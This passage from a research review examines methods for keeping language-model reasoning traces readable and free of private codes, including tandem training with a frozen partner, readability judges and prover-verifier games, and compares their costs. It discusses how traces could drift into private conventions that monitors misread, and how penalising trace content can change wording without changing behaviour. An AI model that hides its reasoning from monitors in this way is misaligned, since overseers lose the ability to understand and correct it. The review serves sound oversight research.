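Viteri and colleagues also gave the Llama model's GSM8K traces to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. As the Llama model's training went on, its traces helped all three predict the right answers better. Viteri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is in natural language, because GPT-2 is unlikely to be able to decode anything sophisticated. This is good evidence against a code that only the model that wrote it can read, but GPT-2 could copy an answer stated in the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that models reading a finished trace mostly follow a stated answer and pay less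 attention to the steps before it. Viteri and colleagues leave tests with human readers to future work.

### A reader that never changes

A reader that doesn't learn can't join a private code. In the example with 391, accuracy was $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$, where $a$ is the chance that the model writes "composite" and $b$ the chance that it reads the words in the usual way. If a frozen reader keeps $b$ at 0.95, accuracy becomes

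$$0.05 + 0.9a$$

This rises with $a$, so training pushes the writer towards "composite" even if it initially preferred "prime". Lazaridou and colleagues' fixed listener worked on the same principle. Separate runs that share a frozen reader should also be more likely to settle on the same code, because each has to adapt to that reader's habits.

West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, went further and had the frozen model write part of each solution. They call the model in training the senior and its frozen, usually weaker partner the junior. At regular points, a coin toss decides which model writes next. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the senior has to write text that the junior can continue without a mistake that makes the answer wrong.

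Suppose the senior uses "harbor" as a private convention, and the word raises its accuracy from 80% to 90% if it continues by itself. If the junior takes over after "harbor", it interprets the word literally and accuracy drops to 40%. When both cases are equally likely, accuracy averages 65%, so the senior does better without the word. Longer private phrases are also likely to be interrupted. If a coin flip after every word determines which model writes the next one, the senior has only a one in eight chance of finishing a four-word phrase it has started.

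West and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with two versions of Llama 2. The senior had learned from the dataset's worked solutions to repeat each calculation in double angle brackets. The junior, a chat model, didn't use this notation. Within 20 updates, the share of the senior's solutions that contained the notation fell from 99% to 0%. The senior stayed more accurate than the junior, but it started at 39% and the junior at 24%, so it could have lost some accuracy and still stayed ahead.

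The notation came from supervised fine-tuning and any programmer could learn it, so the experiment shows that the method can remove an existing habit but doesn't show that it prevents private codes. In other runs, the junior answered in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, and the senior switched to the junior's language. A frozen reader therefore keeps traces readable to itself, which helps people only if they read much as it does.

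In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to RLVR. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the senior, on competition mathematics, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the junior. A coin toss decided which model wrote each word. They didn't wait for the end of a sentence to switch models, because the senior could then have kept control by never ending one.

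When the tandem-trained senior worked alone, it was about as accurate as a model trained by ordinary RLVR. The researchers then had each model alternate with the junior, one reasoning step at a time. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. The tandem-trained senior kept 99.8% of its solo score, while the ordinary model kept 94.3%.

The traces themselves differed much less. Jiao and colleagues measured how well the junior could predict each trace, token by token. Their figures correspond to an average probability of about 89% per token for tandem training and 88% for ordinary training, with no difference on AIME problems. In this experiment, ordinary RLVR had evidently not moved the model far from its original language. A few unusual words at important steps could still matter without changing the average much.

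The better results with the junior may have other causes. Jiao and colleagues point out that a team can succeed because the senior corrects the junior's errors, or because both partly solve the problem for themselves, even if the junior doesn't understand the senior's reasoning. They also tried ordinary RLVR with an explicit penalty for moving away from the junior, but it didn't achieve the same combination of accuracy and compatibility. Training with the frozen junior therefore seems to do more than keep the senior's wording close to the starting model's.

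### Pressure on the trace itself

A developer could also have another model judge how readable a trace is and make the result part of the reward. *ReFIne* (2025), a framework for more trustworthy reasoning models, uses such a judge for evaluation. The judge compares two traces for organisation, flow and clear language, and is instructed to treat equations as plain text and ignore whether they are correct. A reward of this kind would probably discourage "they parted disclaim marinade", but "the aggregator may reject this value" would pass even if the model used those words in a private sense.

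Developers also train traces for reasons other than readability. R1's helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, but its safety reward depended on the whole response, including the trace. Penalising a trace's content can change its wording without changing the model's behaviour. The language reward is narrower, since it depends on which language the model uses and not on the content of the trace.

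Fine-tuning on example traces can also make reasoning less readable. OpenAI included traces in o3's safety training, which appears to have unintentionally increased the repeated filler. DeepSeek used readable examples to make R1's traces easier to read, and this apparently worked. The effect therefore depends on which traces developers use and what they then do with the model.

### What readability costs

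Sullivan and Koller's Theorem 3 doesn't show how much keeping traces readable reduces accuracy, because its measure of drift also counts improvements in the answers. In the experiments, the reduction ranges from too small to measure in Jiao and colleagues' tandem training to clear in the prover-verifier games.

Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate may be too high because their prover had to use the same text to find the answer and to explain it. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable proof. They also note that they could have stopped correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

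Simple translators exist for the final prose of some models. Sullivan and Koller mention one that turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", written in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, into "Only owners can merge". A reader can also check a proof without knowing how the model found it. But a monitor needs to know what the model was thinking, so it would need a faithful translation of the trace, and someone would have to check that translation.

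Some readable models perform very well. In the comparison by Roytburg and colleagues, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 ranked near the top for both accuracy and usefulness to weaker readers. Magistral-Small produced the least useful traces and solved only 62% of the problems, compared with 70% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. Models can evidently be hard to follow without gaining any accuracy. But GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy and a low rank for usefulness, so the comparison doesn't rule out a tradeoff between readability and accuracy. Because these models differ in far more than readability, a controlled comparison such as DeepSeek's language test is better evidence, even though it covers only one small model.

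Traces that are more useful to readers may also be longer. R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B all ranked in the top four for usefulness and averaged between 3,783 and 4,767 tokens per trace, while Gemma-3-12B ranked seventh and averaged 686. A developer who penalises long traces to save money may remove some steps that a weaker reader needs.

The argument that keeping traces readable reduces performance more rests mostly on harder tasks. Jiao and colleagues cite analyses that attribute part of RLVR's gains to the places where the trained model departs furthest from its starting point. They also mention that GPT-6 Astra solved games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark while planning in an algebraic shorthand it had invented. But a model can depart from its starting point by choosing a better step in plain English, and a model that uses shorthand might have done just as well without it.

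No one has publicly tested any of the methods on tasks far beyond the starting model's abilities. Sullivan and Koller expect the most drift on such tasks. A weak frozen reader might also limit the writer on them, because the reader couldn't follow some correct arguments even in plain English. For problems like those in these experiments, developers can probably keep traces much more readable with a modest loss of accuracy.

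The table shows how each choice relates to the three claims. None of these experiments compared traces from sibling runs, so the entries for arbitrariness and specificity are based on how the methods work and on tests with outside readers.

| Choice | Claim addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable traces before reinforcement learning | Drift | R1 became more readable, but a smaller model with the same start began to mix languages | Data preparation; no clear loss of accuracy |
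| Language reward | Drift, between languages only | Kept the language stable in a 7-billion-parameter model | Slightly worse coding, similar mathematics |
| KL penalty | Drift, and arbitrary use of rare words | Small penalties didn't keep R1-Zero or Kirchner and colleagues' prover readable | A strong penalty also restricts useful learning |
| Prover-verifier games | Drift and specificity | People checked solutions faster and more accurately | Lower accuracy than training for correctness alone |
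| Answering from the trace alone | None directly, but the model relies more on its trace | Traces also helped three other models | 3.6 percentage points on average |
| Frozen partner (tandem training) | All three, relative to that partner | Special notation fell from 99% to 0%; a later model kept 99.8% of its solo score with its partner | No clear loss in the later test; a second model has to run during training |
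| Diverse group of readers | Specificity | A proposal without an experiment | Unknown |
| Safety fine-tuning on example traces | None | Appears to have increased o3's filler | Less readable traces |
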